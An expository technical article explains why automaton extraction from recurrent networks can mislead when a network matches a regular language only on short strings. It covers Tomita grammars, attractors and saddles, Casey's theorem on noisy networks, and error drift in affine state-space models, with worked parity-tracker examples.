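# Why automaton extraction fails on recurrent networks that only approximate a regular language

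## Recurrent networks, finite automata and the two ways extraction can fail

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) also reads this way, but it moves among a finite set of states, and a person can draw it on paper and check it. Automaton extraction is the attempt to derive from a trained recurrent network a DFA that accepts and rejects the same strings. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) traces finite automata back to 1956 work by Kleene and Minsky that was partly meant to model early neural networks. Extraction often succeeds when a network has learned a simple language completely, but it has difficulty when the network matches the language only on short strings.

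### Regular languages and their automata

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, and it is regular when some deterministic finite automaton (DFA) accepts exactly the strings in it. A DFA has a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It begins in the start state, follows one transition per symbol, and accepts the string if the last state is an accepting state.

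One simple regular language consists of the block ab repeated zero or more times: the empty string, ab, abab and so on. Its automaton has an accepting start state, q0, and a rejecting state, q1. The symbol a leads from q0 to q1, and b leads from q1 back to q0. Any other symbol from either state leads to a rejecting dead state, which no symbol leaves. The string ab passes through q1 and ends in q0, so the automaton accepts it. The string aba ends in q1, and abb ends in the dead state. Both are outside the language, but only aba can be extended to a string in it.

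A machine can recognize a regular language with a fixed amount of memory, however long the input. This makes regular languages a natural test of state tracking, the ability to keep a record up to date as changes arrive. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), for example, the task is to read a sequence of inputs, each of which triggers a transition in a DFA, and give the DFA's state after each one. Parity is about the simplest case. A string of 0s and 1s has even parity when it contains an even number of 1s, and a machine can check this for a string of any length with a single bit of memory that it flips at every 1.

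### When two histories count as the same state

The parity bit works because most of a string's contents don't affect which continuations lead to even parity. The same continuations do so after 0110 as after 000, so a machine can treat the two strings alike. John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this into a general criterion in 1957. Two strings u and v are equivalent for a language when, for every string w, uw and vw are either both in the language or both outside it. A language is regular exactly when this relation divides all strings into finitely many classes. The number of classes, which is two for parity, equals the number of states in the language's smallest DFA.

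Minimization applies the same test to the states of an existing automaton. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) defines the future of a state as the set of strings that lead from it to acceptance. Merging states with equal futures doesn't change the answer on any string, and the automaton is minimal once all futures differ. Each regular language has only one minimal automaton, apart from the names of its states. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) points out that one can therefore check whether two regular languages are equal by comparing their minimal automata.

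Moore's algorithm, which both works analyze, shows how much testing this takes. It first separates accepting from rejecting states, then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats until nothing splits. With n states, there are two groups at the start and at most n at the end, so n − 2 rounds suffice, and any two states with different futures differ on some continuation of at most n − 2 symbols. A finite set of short tests is therefore conclusive for a DFA of known size, but for a network there is usually no known n to limit the length of the tests.

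### The Tomita grammars

Most extraction experiments use the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over the alphabet of 0 and 1. They come from research on learning automata from examples. In *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing*, Tomita (1982) started with example strings inside and outside a language and modified an automaton step by step until it accepted all the examples in the language and rejected the rest.

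| Grammar | Strings in the language | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | the block 10, repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be empty | 5 |

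The state counts follow from the Myhill-Nerode criterion and include the dead state where there is one. They agree with *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018), which puts the largest of these automata at five states. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of three to six.

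The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Grammars 1, 2 and 7 accept very few long strings, and a single misplaced symbol often determines the answer, whatever follows. In grammars 5 and 6, changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes it a rejected string, so a network has to carry a count correctly through the whole input. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), the networks were 100% accurate on every grammar except 6, and the machines extracted from them matched the known minimal ones. For grammar 6, which has only three states, both the network and the extracted machine fell short.

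### Networks as state machines

The simplest common recurrent network computes its next hidden state as h′ = tanh(Uh + Vx), where h is the current hidden state, x is a vector that encodes the incoming symbol, and U and V are matrices learned in training. The tanh function maps every number into the range between −1 and 1. After the last symbol, a readout, such as a weighted sum with a threshold, turns the hidden state into "accept" or "reject". The widely used LSTM and GRU designs add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Much of the extraction literature uses second-order networks, which multiply hidden-state values by input values. If each symbol has its own input unit, the update is h′ = g(Wₓh), with a separate matrix Wₓ for each symbol x and a squashing function g.

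All of these networks are deterministic, meaning that a given hidden state and symbol always produce the same next hidden state. So, as Weiss and colleagues note, one can interpret such a network as a deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine. It may be infinite because every new string may bring the network to a vector it has never produced before. An extraction method has to work out which vectors count as the same state, and there are two main ways to do this.

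### Two families of extraction methods

One family of extraction methods groups hidden states by where they lie. Wang and colleagues run the trained network on many strings, record the hidden state after every symbol, and sort these vectors into k clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centers. Each cluster becomes a state. For each cluster and symbol, they keep only the most frequent next cluster as the transition, and then minimize the resulting automaton. An older variant cuts every dimension of the hidden state into q equal intervals and treats each resulting cell as a state. Weiss and colleagues tried this with q = 2 on their own networks, the smallest of which had 2⁵⁰ cells, and after 1,000 seconds they had incomplete automata, often with more than 60,000 states. Both variants use closeness between vectors as a proxy for whether the network would classify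 every continuation the same way from each. Wang and colleagues justify this with the hypothesis that the hidden states of a well-trained network should fall into well-separated regions that correspond to the states of some DFA.

The other family starts from strings and the network's outputs on them. L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, learns a DFA by querying a "teacher". A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes a whole DFA, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the DFA and the language differ. L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns. If two rows differ, some continuation separates the two prefixes, so by the Myhill-Nerode criterion they must lead to different states. Once the table yields a complete set of transitions, L* proposes the corresponding DFA, and each counterexample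 adds a column and starts another round. Weiss and colleagues use the trained network as the teacher and answer membership queries by running it. Exact equivalence queries are probably intractable, so the method compares the proposed DFA with a coarse partition of the hidden states and, wherever the two disagree, runs the network to find out which is wrong. For some networks this takes very long and leads to more than 30,000 states, so the researchers set a time limit and take the last DFA that L* proposed.

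The query method works well under good conditions. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on small random regular languages, and the method recovered exactly the language of the training data from 36 of them.

### Three objects and two gaps

A match of that kind is with the target language, the regular language on which the researchers trained the network, and not necessarily with the network's language, the set of strings of any length that the trained network accepts. The extracted automaton has a third language. The distinction matters only when these languages differ, in which case extraction can go wrong in two places.

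The network may differ from the target language. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses and reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their search for counterexamples soon found 25.net, which the network accepted although it has no @ sign. They call such cases "annoyingly frequent". A perfect extraction from this network would return an automaton that also accepts 25.net, and anyone who compared that automaton with the definition of an email address would wrongly conclude that the extraction had failed.

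The automaton may also lack fidelity, meaning that it differs from the network. This gap is harder to notice because it can make the result look better. Wang and colleagues found that some of their extracted automata classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. Such an automaton is a better recognizer for the grammar on those strings, but it misdescribes the network wherever it corrects the network's mistakes. The results of Weiss and colleagues contain a small example. Their network for Tomita grammar 6 scored 99.94% on the development set, but their method returned the exact automaton for the grammar, so the two must disagree on the few strings that the network misclassified.

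Accuracy at the training lengths does not measure either gap at longer lengths. For any length n, infinitely many languages agree with the target on every string of up to n symbols but differ from it on longer ones, and recent experiments suggest that trained networks often learn one of these languages. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent Transformers to track five colored balls through a series of swaps. These models apply one block of layers repeatedly to the whole input, so they differ from the networks described above. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, a small model tracked every ball correctly in 100% of new examples of that length, 90.6% of examples with 11 to 19 swaps, and 4.6% of those with 20 to 40. Beyond 40 swaps, its accuracy was at chance. A larger model reached 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps but was still near chance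 on the longest sequences.

Some networks that fit short inputs also work on longer ones, but training accuracy alone does not show which ones will. A theorem in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) states that a network that relies on a quantity that drifts with length, such as a recurrent state, can fit the same short inputs as a sound procedure and fail on longer ones. In the paper's experiments, its own machine fitted inputs of up to 40 symbols in 30 runs, and 27 of those runs also succeeded on inputs of up to 500 symbols. A Transformer that reversed strings of length 40 without error was at chance by length 50.

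The same caution applies to fidelity, because an automaton that agrees with its network on every short string may disagree with it on longer ones. A fidelity score therefore holds only for the string lengths tested. Weiss and colleagues found that, for GRU networks trained on ten-state languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000. This is good evidence about those networks, but it does not carry over to a network whose hidden state slowly decays.

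### A leaky parity tracker

A network with one hidden unit that accepts strings with an even number of 1s can show both gaps. The hidden state starts at h = 1. A 0 maps h to 0.98h, a 1 maps h to −0.98h, and the network accepts when h exceeds 0.1 after the last symbol. In the notation above, this is a second-order network with no squashing function. The sign of h records the parity, and the factor 0.98 is the leak, which shrinks h toward 0 with each symbol.

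After the string 11, for instance, h is 0.9604 and the network accepts; one more 1 gives about −0.941, and it rejects. In general, after n symbols of which k are 1s,

h = (−1)ᵏ × 0.98ⁿ.

When the parity is odd, h is negative, so the network correctly rejects strings of every length. When the parity is even, h equals 0.98ⁿ, and the network is right as long as this is above 0.1. Since 0.98¹¹³ is about 0.102 and 0.98¹¹⁴ is about 0.0999, the network classifies every string of up to 113 symbols correctly and rejects every longer one. Its horizon, the greatest length up to which it classifies every string correctly, is therefore 113.

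The horizon depends only on the leak factor and the threshold. The condition 0.98ⁿ > 0.1 holds when n is less than ln 10 / ln(1/0.98), which is about 113.97. With a leak factor of 0.99 the horizon would be 229, and with 0.999 it would be 2,301. A factor closer to 1 postpones the failure, but any factor below 1 eventually leads to it.

Ordinary tests would not catch the fault. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) train and validate on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, then use a separate test set of 51 to 100 to measure generalization to longer strings. The tracker would score 100% on both validation and test sets. On random strings of length 200, the length of Merrill and Tsilivis's development strings, it would be right about half the time, because it rejects them all and about half have odd parity.

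The target language here is the set of all even-parity strings, but the network accepts only those with at most 113 symbols. A two-state parity automaton extracted from the network would match the target exactly and agree with the network on every string of up to 113 symbols. On longer strings, the automaton would accept those with even parity, while the network would reject them. An automaton that matched the network at every length would have to count symbols as well as track parity, which takes more than a hundred states, and it would differ from the target only by rejecting even-parity strings longer than 113 symbols.

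## How a network handles short strings without stable states

The leaky parity tracker fails on long strings because each symbol shrinks its hidden state and nothing restores it. To fix this, a repaired tracker maps h to tanh(1.5h) instead of 0.98h on a 0, and to −tanh(1.5h) on a 1. It still starts at h = 1 and uses an acceptance threshold of 0.1. During a run of 0s, h goes from 1 to 0.905, 0.876, 0.865 and 0.861, then stays near 0.859 however long the run lasts. Both trackers are right on every string of up to 113 symbols, so testing them on those strings cannot show which one has stable states.

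### Each symbol as a map on the hidden states

After training, the weights no longer change, so each input symbol defines a map from each hidden state to the next. Repeating the symbol applies the same map each time. A hidden state that the map leaves unchanged is a fixed point. If all nearby hidden states move towards it as the symbol repeats, the fixed point is an attractor, and the hidden states that converge to it form its basin. A repellor is a fixed point that drives nearby states away. A saddle, which needs at least two hidden units, draws states in along some directions and drives them away along others.

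With a single hidden unit, the slope of the map at a fixed point determines whether the point is an attractor or a repellor, because each step multiplies a small error by roughly that slope. In the leaky tracker, the map for 0 has one fixed point, h = 0, with a slope of 0.98, and every hidden state lies in its basin. Positive and negative values therefore move slowly towards the same point, until the readout no longer separates the two parities. Hidden states that require different future answers become indistinguishable, which is called collapse.

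The repaired tracker has three fixed points on input 0. The slope at h = 0 is 1.5, so this point is a repellor and separates two basins. Positive values go to the attractor at 0.859 and negative values to the one at −0.859. The slope at both attractors is about 0.39, so an error of 0.1 falls below 0.001 within five steps. The map for input 1 also reverses the sign, so under repeated 1s the hidden state approaches an attracting cycle that alternates between 0.859 and −0.859, and the tracker is correct for strings of every length.

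Both trackers have an attractor for 0. The leaky tracker fails because it has only one such attractor, while the parity automaton has two states that a 0 must leave unchanged.

### Loops and attractors

A transition that leads from a state back to itself is a loop. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tino, Horne and colleagues, 1995) works out what loops and cycles require of a network that reproduces an automaton exactly. If the symbol x has a loop in state q, the network's map for x must send the set of hidden states that represent q into itself. If x instead leads through a cycle of m states, applying the map m times must send each of the m corresponding sets into itself.

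This condition does not strictly require an attractor, because a map that left every hidden state unchanged would satisfy it for any number of loops. But such a map would also preserve every error, and small errors from many steps can add up until the hidden state is in the wrong place. An attractor prevents this buildup by removing errors as they arise.

In the experiments of Tino and colleagues, networks that learned a machine completely formed attractors. The machines emit an output symbol at every step instead of accepting or rejecting the string at the end, and the networks are second-order, with hidden values between 0 and 1. One machine has three states, A, B and C. The symbol a keeps the machine in place when it is in A or C, while b switches it between A and B and keeps it in C. The researchers covered the hidden-state space of a two-neuron network with a fine grid and followed the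 path from every grid point. When a was repeated, they found one attractor among the hidden states for A and another among those for C. When b was repeated, they found an attractor for C and an attracting cycle that alternated between A and B. A second machine had a cycle of five states, which a three-neuron network represented with an attracting cycle of period five.

The paper also shows that if the hidden states for a looping state gather around a corner of the hidden-state space, where every value is close to 0 or 1, multiplying all the weights by a large enough factor guarantees an attractor near that corner. A network that starts training with small random weights has only one attractor, so training has to create the others.

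### Four loops and two attractors

Tino and colleagues then trained a two-neuron network on a machine that needs four attractors for the symbol a. The machine has states A, B, C and D. The symbol b moves it from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, where further b's leave it in D. The symbol a never changes the state, and it produces the output 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the state. The training strings reached B, C and D with one, two and three b's, and they contained at most five a's in a row.

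The researchers tracked the attractors of the map for a throughout training. There was one at first and two from epoch 59. A third existed from about epoch 138 to epoch 321, when it merged with a saddle point and both disappeared. The final network therefore had fewer stable states than it had earlier in training. Since no training string had more than five a's in a row, the training error did not depend on how the network handled longer runs.

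The trained network reproduced the training set perfectly with only two attractors. One, near the corner (0, 1), handled the loop in A, and the other, near (1, 0), handled the loop in D. The network had no stable state for B or C. It still correctly output a run of 2s for a run of a's after the string b, and a run of 3s after bb.

It could do so because of a saddle between the two attractors. Write u and v for the values of the two neurons. With the coefficients that the paper prints for epoch 1,000, the map for a is

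u′ = g(8.61u − 3.96v), v′ = g(−3.08u + 5.17v),

where g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each neuron excites itself and inhibits the other. Solving for the fixed points gives the two attractors, at about (0.02, 0.99) and (1.00, 0.06), and a saddle at about (0.41, 0.98). The line of hidden states that lead exactly into the saddle is the border between the two basins. Near the saddle, each a shrinks distances along this border to about 8% and multiplies distances away from it by about 2.1.

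A hidden state that starts very close to the border first moves along it towards the saddle. It stays there for several steps while its tiny distance from the border doubles with each a, then moves towards the attractor on its own side. Training had placed the hidden state for B just on D's side of the border and the one for C just on A's side. The output layer had learned to output 2 and 3 for hidden states in the two narrow strips next to the border, and Tino and colleagues report that this took up most of the later training.

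This arrangement requires precise moves on the symbol b. The first b must move the hidden state from A to a point close to the border, the second to a point close to the border on the other side, and the third into the basin of D. The network answered correctly for up to eight a's after b and up to ten after bb. With more a's, B turned into D and C turned into A.

More precise training would not make such a network reliable, because each extra a divides the room for error by about 2.1. To remain near the border for eight repetitions, the hidden state must start about 390 times closer to it than the distance at which the answer changes; for ten repetitions, it must start about 1,700 times closer. A hidden state exactly on the border would converge to the saddle and stay there, but the slightest error would push it to one side, and B and C could not both use the same point.

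The two-neuron network probably could not have formed four attractors with its pattern of excitation and inhibition. Tino and colleagues prove that maps with this pattern have no fixed point with both values below 0.5, so attractors can lie near only three of the four corners of the state space. With three neurons, the state space has eight corners. The three-neuron network they trained on the same machine formed four attractors, the last around epoch 121, and generalized correctly. The paper describes only one network of each size, so it does not show how often a third neuron would be enough.

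Other work from the period found both outcomes. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) describes a familiar problem in which the clusters of hidden states blur and then merge on strings longer than those in training. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. A network trained on short strings can therefore develop the saddle mechanism but does not have to.

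### The state degradation diagram

Tino and colleagues devised the state degradation diagram to find out which states decay and what they turn into. Building it requires the target automaton and the trained network, but no access to the hidden states. The procedure for the symbol a is as follows.

1. List the automaton states in which a has a loop. For each such state q, choose a shortest string that leads to it.
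2. Choose a few short test words on which each of these states produces a different output. No test word may itself repeat a in a looping state, because the test would then add to the decay.
3. For every i from 1 to a limit N, reset the network, feed it the string for q followed by i copies of a, and then feed it a test word.
4. Compare the network's output on the test word with the automaton's output from q. If they differ but the network's output matches what the automaton would produce from another state p, draw an arrow from q to p.

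In the four-state machine, the test word a is enough because the output (1, 2, 3 or 4) identifies the state. At the paper's limit of N = 100, this takes 400 runs. A network that reproduces the automaton exactly has no arrows for any symbol.

The converse does not hold, because the diagram covers only repetitions up to N. For the leaky tracker and the symbol 0, a diagram with N = 100 would have no arrows, although the network fails at 114 symbols. With N = 200 and the test words 0 and 1, the diagram would have two arrows, because a decayed even state gives the odd state's answer on the test word 0, and a decayed odd state gives the even state's answer on the test word 1. Neither arrow describes the network properly, because the hidden state has shrunk so far that the network rejects every continuation, which no state of the parity automaton does.

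A second experiment by Tino and colleagues produced a decayed state of the same kind, outside the target automaton. The target, from a 1989 set of benchmark circuits, has seven states and four input symbols, and every state has a loop on the symbol *a*. The researchers trained a six-neuron network on 3,500 strings of 3 to 35 symbols. Almost all the correct outputs were 0, so training tended towards a trivial one-state solution that always answers 0. After 53 epochs, the network did well on short test strings and poorly on long ones. Its map for *a* had four attractors. Three corresponded to the loops in states 4, 6 and 7, but the fourth, S₀, did not correspond to any state of the automaton, even on short strings.

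| State of the machine | Copies of a before it decays | What it turns into |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | state 2 |
| 5 | 8 | state 1 |
| 1 | 27 | S₀ |
| 2 | 40 | S₀ |
| 4, 6 and 7 | no decay found | |

Decay can thus happen in stages. From state 5, the hidden state first enters the region that serves as state 1 on short strings, then moves on to S₀. States 3 and 2 form a similar chain. Four states of the machine end up sharing one attractor, even though they require different answers on later input.

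The training data may explain why these faults persisted. If the four symbols were about equally common, eight a's in a row would begin at one position in 65,536. The training set had at most 122,500 positions, so on average it would contain fewer than two such runs. The network could get nearly every training string right without a stable state 5.

If a network's hidden state stays in the right region only on short strings, an extraction method that uses only those strings may return the correct automaton even though the network fails on longer ones.

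### Casey's theorem on noisy networks

The attractors in these experiments were observed in particular networks, but Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved a general result for networks that perform the computation of a finite automaton under noise. If a network still gives the right answer on all strings when an error of up to some fixed size ε may enter the hidden state at every step, its hidden-state space must contain separate regions that correspond to the states of the minimal automaton. Carrasco and colleagues describe these regions as closed and non-overlapping, with an interior, so none of them is a single point or a thin line. Tino and colleagues add that wherever the minimal automaton has a loop on a symbol, the map for that symbol must have an attractor.

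Casey also concluded, as a corollary, that a noisy network with a finite number of hidden units can perform only finite-state computations. Two years later, *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) corrected a technical error in the corollary's proof. Casey's result assumes a limit on the size of the errors. Carrasco and colleagues cite a later result by Maass and Sontag that under unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, recurrent networks cannot even recognize all regular languages.

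A short calculation proves that the repaired tracker meets the conditions of the theorem. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a page on recurrent networks and finite-state machines, states that the main requirement is that, for every state and symbol, the network's map must send the whole region for that state into the region for the next state. Let the interval from 0.5 to 1 stand for even parity and the interval from −1 to −0.5 for odd parity. Since tanh(0.75) is about 0.635 and tanh(1.5) is about 0.905, a 0 sends the even interval to values between 0.635 and 0.905, which are inside the same interval. A 1 sends it to values between −0.905 and −0.635, which are inside the odd interval. The odd interval behaves symmetrically. The hidden state therefore stays in the correct region for strings of any length, even with an error of up to 0.09 at every step.

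No such intervals exist for the leaky tracker. If the even region starts at some positive value c, reading a 0 moves the state from c to 0.98c, which is outside the region. If the acceptance threshold were lowered from 0.1 to 0, the tracker would be right on every string in exact arithmetic, because 0.98ⁿ never reaches 0, but it would still have no attractor for either parity. The example shows that Casey's theorem depends on the noise, but doesn't contradict it, because a constant error of any size at each step would eventually outweigh what is left of the hidden state.

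The theorem also assumes that the network is right on strings of all lengths, so it doesn't apply to a network that is right only on short strings. The four-state machine has four loops on a, but the two-neuron network could reproduce its training set with two attractors because it had to be right for only five repetitions. Perfect accuracy up to length 50 or 100 therefore doesn't guarantee separate, stable regions. Clustering methods rest on the hypothesis that well-trained networks have such regions, which needs evidence from longer strings or from the maps.

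The contrapositive of the theorem can expose a fault in a network without anyone having to find a string on which it fails. If the minimal automaton has four loops on a symbol but the network's map for that symbol has only two attractors, the network cannot be performing the automaton's computation robustly, whatever its test accuracy.

The theorem also applies to the language that a network actually accepts. The leaky tracker accepts even-parity strings of up to 113 symbols, and does so reliably if the noise is small enough. In the minimal automaton for that language, the only state with a loop on 0 is the dead state, which the automaton enters when a string is too long. The tracker has exactly one attractor for 0, as the theorem requires for this language, whereas parity needs different dynamics.

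### Late failures on omega-regular languages

Tino's networks had two to six neurons, and their horizons were only slightly longer than the runs in training. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025), in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, report failures in larger networks at several times the training length. Omega-regular languages are the counterpart of regular languages for infinite strings. A deterministic Büchi automaton accepts an infinite string if its run passes through accepting states infinitely often. Pert and colleagues used infinite strings made of a finite beginning u and a block v that repeats forever, and wrote each one as the finite string u$v. These finite strings form a regular language, which is what the networks had to learn.

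The researchers took 27 languages from benchmark specifications for lifts, arbiters and traffic lights, with automata of 3 to 105 states. They trained a simple recurrent network with 256 hidden units for each language on strings of 2 to 64 symbols, then tested it on strings of up to 512. On strings longer than 64 symbols, 23 networks were more than 99.9% accurate, two more were above 98%, and the remaining two averaged 81.5% and 76.8%. Accuracy on long strings did not correlate significantly with the number of states.

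Both failing networks had perfect accuracy at the training lengths and well beyond. One began to fail at length 345 and the other at length 300, and the accuracy of each then fell sharply to 50%. Their validation accuracy on strings of length 512 was also unstable during training. One network reached 100% early and later dropped to 50%, while the other swung between 100% and 50% throughout.

Both target automata had an accepting sink state, which loops on every symbol, so an infinite string is certain to be accepted once the automaton enters that state. Pert and colleagues suggest that the networks had trouble carrying this information through all the symbols that followed, but say the hypothesis needs further investigation. To represent a sink, the network needs a region that every symbol's map sends into itself, so that no sequence of symbols can lead out of it. A separate attractor for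 each symbol would not be enough if the symbols pulled the hidden state towards different places.

These results and the unstable validation accuracy are consistent with a slow loss of the hidden state. Suppose that the leak factor of a parity tracker moved between 0.9956 and 0.9924 during training. The tracker's horizon would then vary between 522 and 301 symbols. Accuracy at length 512 would swing between 100% and about 50%, while accuracy at lengths of up to 64 would stay at 100% and so would not push training towards the higher value. An attractor that appears and vanishes during training, like the third one in Tino's two-neuron network, could produce the same swings.

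But the study doesn't show that either process occurred. Pert and colleagues report no measurements of hidden states, attractors or saddles, and they trained only one network per language, from a single random seed. They also don't say how many of the 25 successful tasks had accepting sinks, so the feature the two failures share may be common among the successes too. A leak, a saddle or a badly placed readout threshold could each cause a sudden fall at length 300. To tell them apart, researchers would have to put each network into the sink state, feed it long runs of the same symbol and of mixed symbols, and record where the hidden state goes.

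## How small state errors add up over long strings

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) measures how hidden-state errors develop in a range of trained networks. It also proves that one popular kind of network cannot correct the errors that matter most for state tracking.

These networks have an affine recurrence. For a given input symbol x, the update multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector:

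h′ = Aₓh + bₓ.

The leaky parity tracker is affine. It multiplies the state h by 0.98 for a 0 and by −0.98 for a 1, and adds nothing. The repaired tracker is not affine, because the slope of tanh depends on h. Chung and colleagues call this second kind of recurrence state-dependent.

Affine recurrences are appealing because they are fast to compute. Applying one affine map after another gives a single affine map, so a computer can combine the maps for many symbols in parallel. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) note in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that this cuts the number of sequential steps for a string of T symbols from about T to about log T. State-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, rely on this parallelism. Because affine maps combine this way, a whole string also acts on the hidden state as one affine map, and the theorem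 starts from this fact.

### Why an affine tracker keeps its errors

Suppose that a network represents each automaton state g by one hidden state c_g. Take a string that returns every automaton state to itself, such as 0 or 11 for parity, and let h → Ah + b be its map. If the network is exact, this map must leave every c_g where it is. For any two automaton states g and k, then,

Ac_g + b = c_g and Ac_k + b = c_k.

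Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b:

A(c_g − c_k) = c_g − c_k.

The matrix A therefore leaves the difference between any two of these hidden states unchanged, along with every weighted sum of such differences. These are the directions that separate the automaton states.

An error δ in one of these directions moves the hidden state from c_g to c_g + δ. After the network reads the string, the hidden state is A(c_g + δ) + b = c_g + δ, so the error stays exactly the same size however often the string repeats, whereas it would shrink if c_g were an attractor.

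With one hidden unit, an affine map multiplies an error and the gap between the two parities by the same number. A multiplier below 1 shrinks both, as in the leaky tracker, a multiplier above 1 enlarges both, and a multiplier of 1 preserves both. The repaired tracker can shrink errors while keeping the parities apart because its slope is below 1 at the two attractors and above 1 at the point between them.

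Chung and colleagues extend the theorem to networks that use several hidden states for one automaton state. If the string only moves these hidden states around within their group, the same subtraction works for the group averages. The subtraction gives no information about two groups with the same average, for example when one surrounds the other.

### From drift to a failure length

Training only approximates the exact map, so each repetition of the string adds a small new error. Let η₀, η₁ and so on be the parts of these errors that lie in the separating directions. The exact part of the map carries old errors forward unchanged, so after t repetitions the total is

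e(t) = e(0) + η₀ + η₁ + … + ηₜ₋₁.

If the new errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total typically grows with the square root of t. If they have a consistent nonzero average, the total grows in proportion to t, which is the simplest form of drift.

Whether the drift causes wrong answers depends on how far apart the automaton states are. Chung and colleagues run a network on many strings and group the hidden states after t symbols by the correct automaton state. R(t) is the average distance of a hidden state from the average of its group, and M(t) is the smallest distance between two group averages. Both are distances after multiplication by the readout weights. Their ratio is

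q(t) = R(t)/M(t).

While q(t) is below 0.5, a hidden state at the average distance from its own group's center is still closer to that center than to any other. If the separation stays at M and drift adds d to the spread at each step, q reaches 0.5 after

T = 0.5M/d

steps. A separation of 2 and a drift of 0.01 per step give T = 0.5 × 2/0.01 = 100 steps.

A third parity tracker starts at h = 1, accepts when h is above 0, and maps h to h + 0.01 on a 0 and to −h + 0.01 on a 1. Without the added 0.01, h would always be 1 or −1 and the tracker would never make a mistake. On a 1 followed by a run of 0s, h should stay at −1 but rises by 0.01 with each symbol. It reaches 0 when the string is 100 symbols long, and at 101 symbols the tracker wrongly accepts the string, which has odd parity. No shorter string causes an error, so the tracker's horizon is 100.

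The crossing time also depends on the number of states. Chung and colleagues consider a cycle of k states spaced evenly around a circle. If the radius is 1, neighboring states are 2 sin(π/k) apart, which is 2 for two states, 1 for six and about 0.105 for sixty. At a drift of 0.01, the crossing times are 100, 50 and about 5 steps.

The ratio does not detect every failure. In the leaky tracker, all strings of the same length and parity lead to the same hidden state, so the spread within each group is zero and q is zero at every length. The network still fails because the group averages move while the acceptance threshold stays fixed. This also shows a gap in the derivation of T, which measures drift from a fixed point, whereas R(t) measures distance from the current average. Drift shared by all strings in a group would move the average too, leaving R(t) unchanged.

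### How far trained networks get

Chung and colleagues tested the theory on finite groups. Each input is a reversible operation, and the network must output the combined effect of all the inputs so far. C2 is parity, and C6 is addition modulo 6. S3, the six ways to rearrange three objects, is the only one of the three in which the order of operations matters. Each group is also an automaton with one state per element, in which every symbol permutes the states.

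The researchers trained each network first on strings of length 2, then on longer ones, up to 60, as accuracy improved. They then tested it on 2,000 random strings at each length from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100, and reported the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90%. This passing length is a looser measure than the horizon, which allows no errors on any string. For every architecture, group and depth, they trained 81 networks, with different settings and three random seeds, and reported the best result.

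| Network | What the update does to the hidden state | C2 | C6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | scales each value by a factor between 0 and 1 | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Negative Mamba | scales each value by a factor between −1 and 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | rotates and shrinks pairs of values | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | rotates without shrinking | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
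| Simple AUSSM | rotates without shrinking; simplified design | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Linear RNN | applies the same matrix for every symbol | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Token-gated RNN | applies one matrix, then factors set by the symbol | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet | shrinks, and can reflect one direction | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | shrinks, and can reflect two directions in turn | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
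| tanh RNN | applies one matrix, then tanh | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | applies one matrix, then factors set by symbol and hidden state | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

*Best passing length with one layer / two layers. A dash means that the network did not complete training up to length 60.*

Only the last two networks are state-dependent, and they passed every test at every length with all three seeds. The affine networks mostly failed between 100 and 400 symbols on C6 and S3, if they learned the task at all. The main exception was the two-layer Token-gated RNN, which reached 1,000 symbols on S3 with its best seed but averaged 467 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 462.

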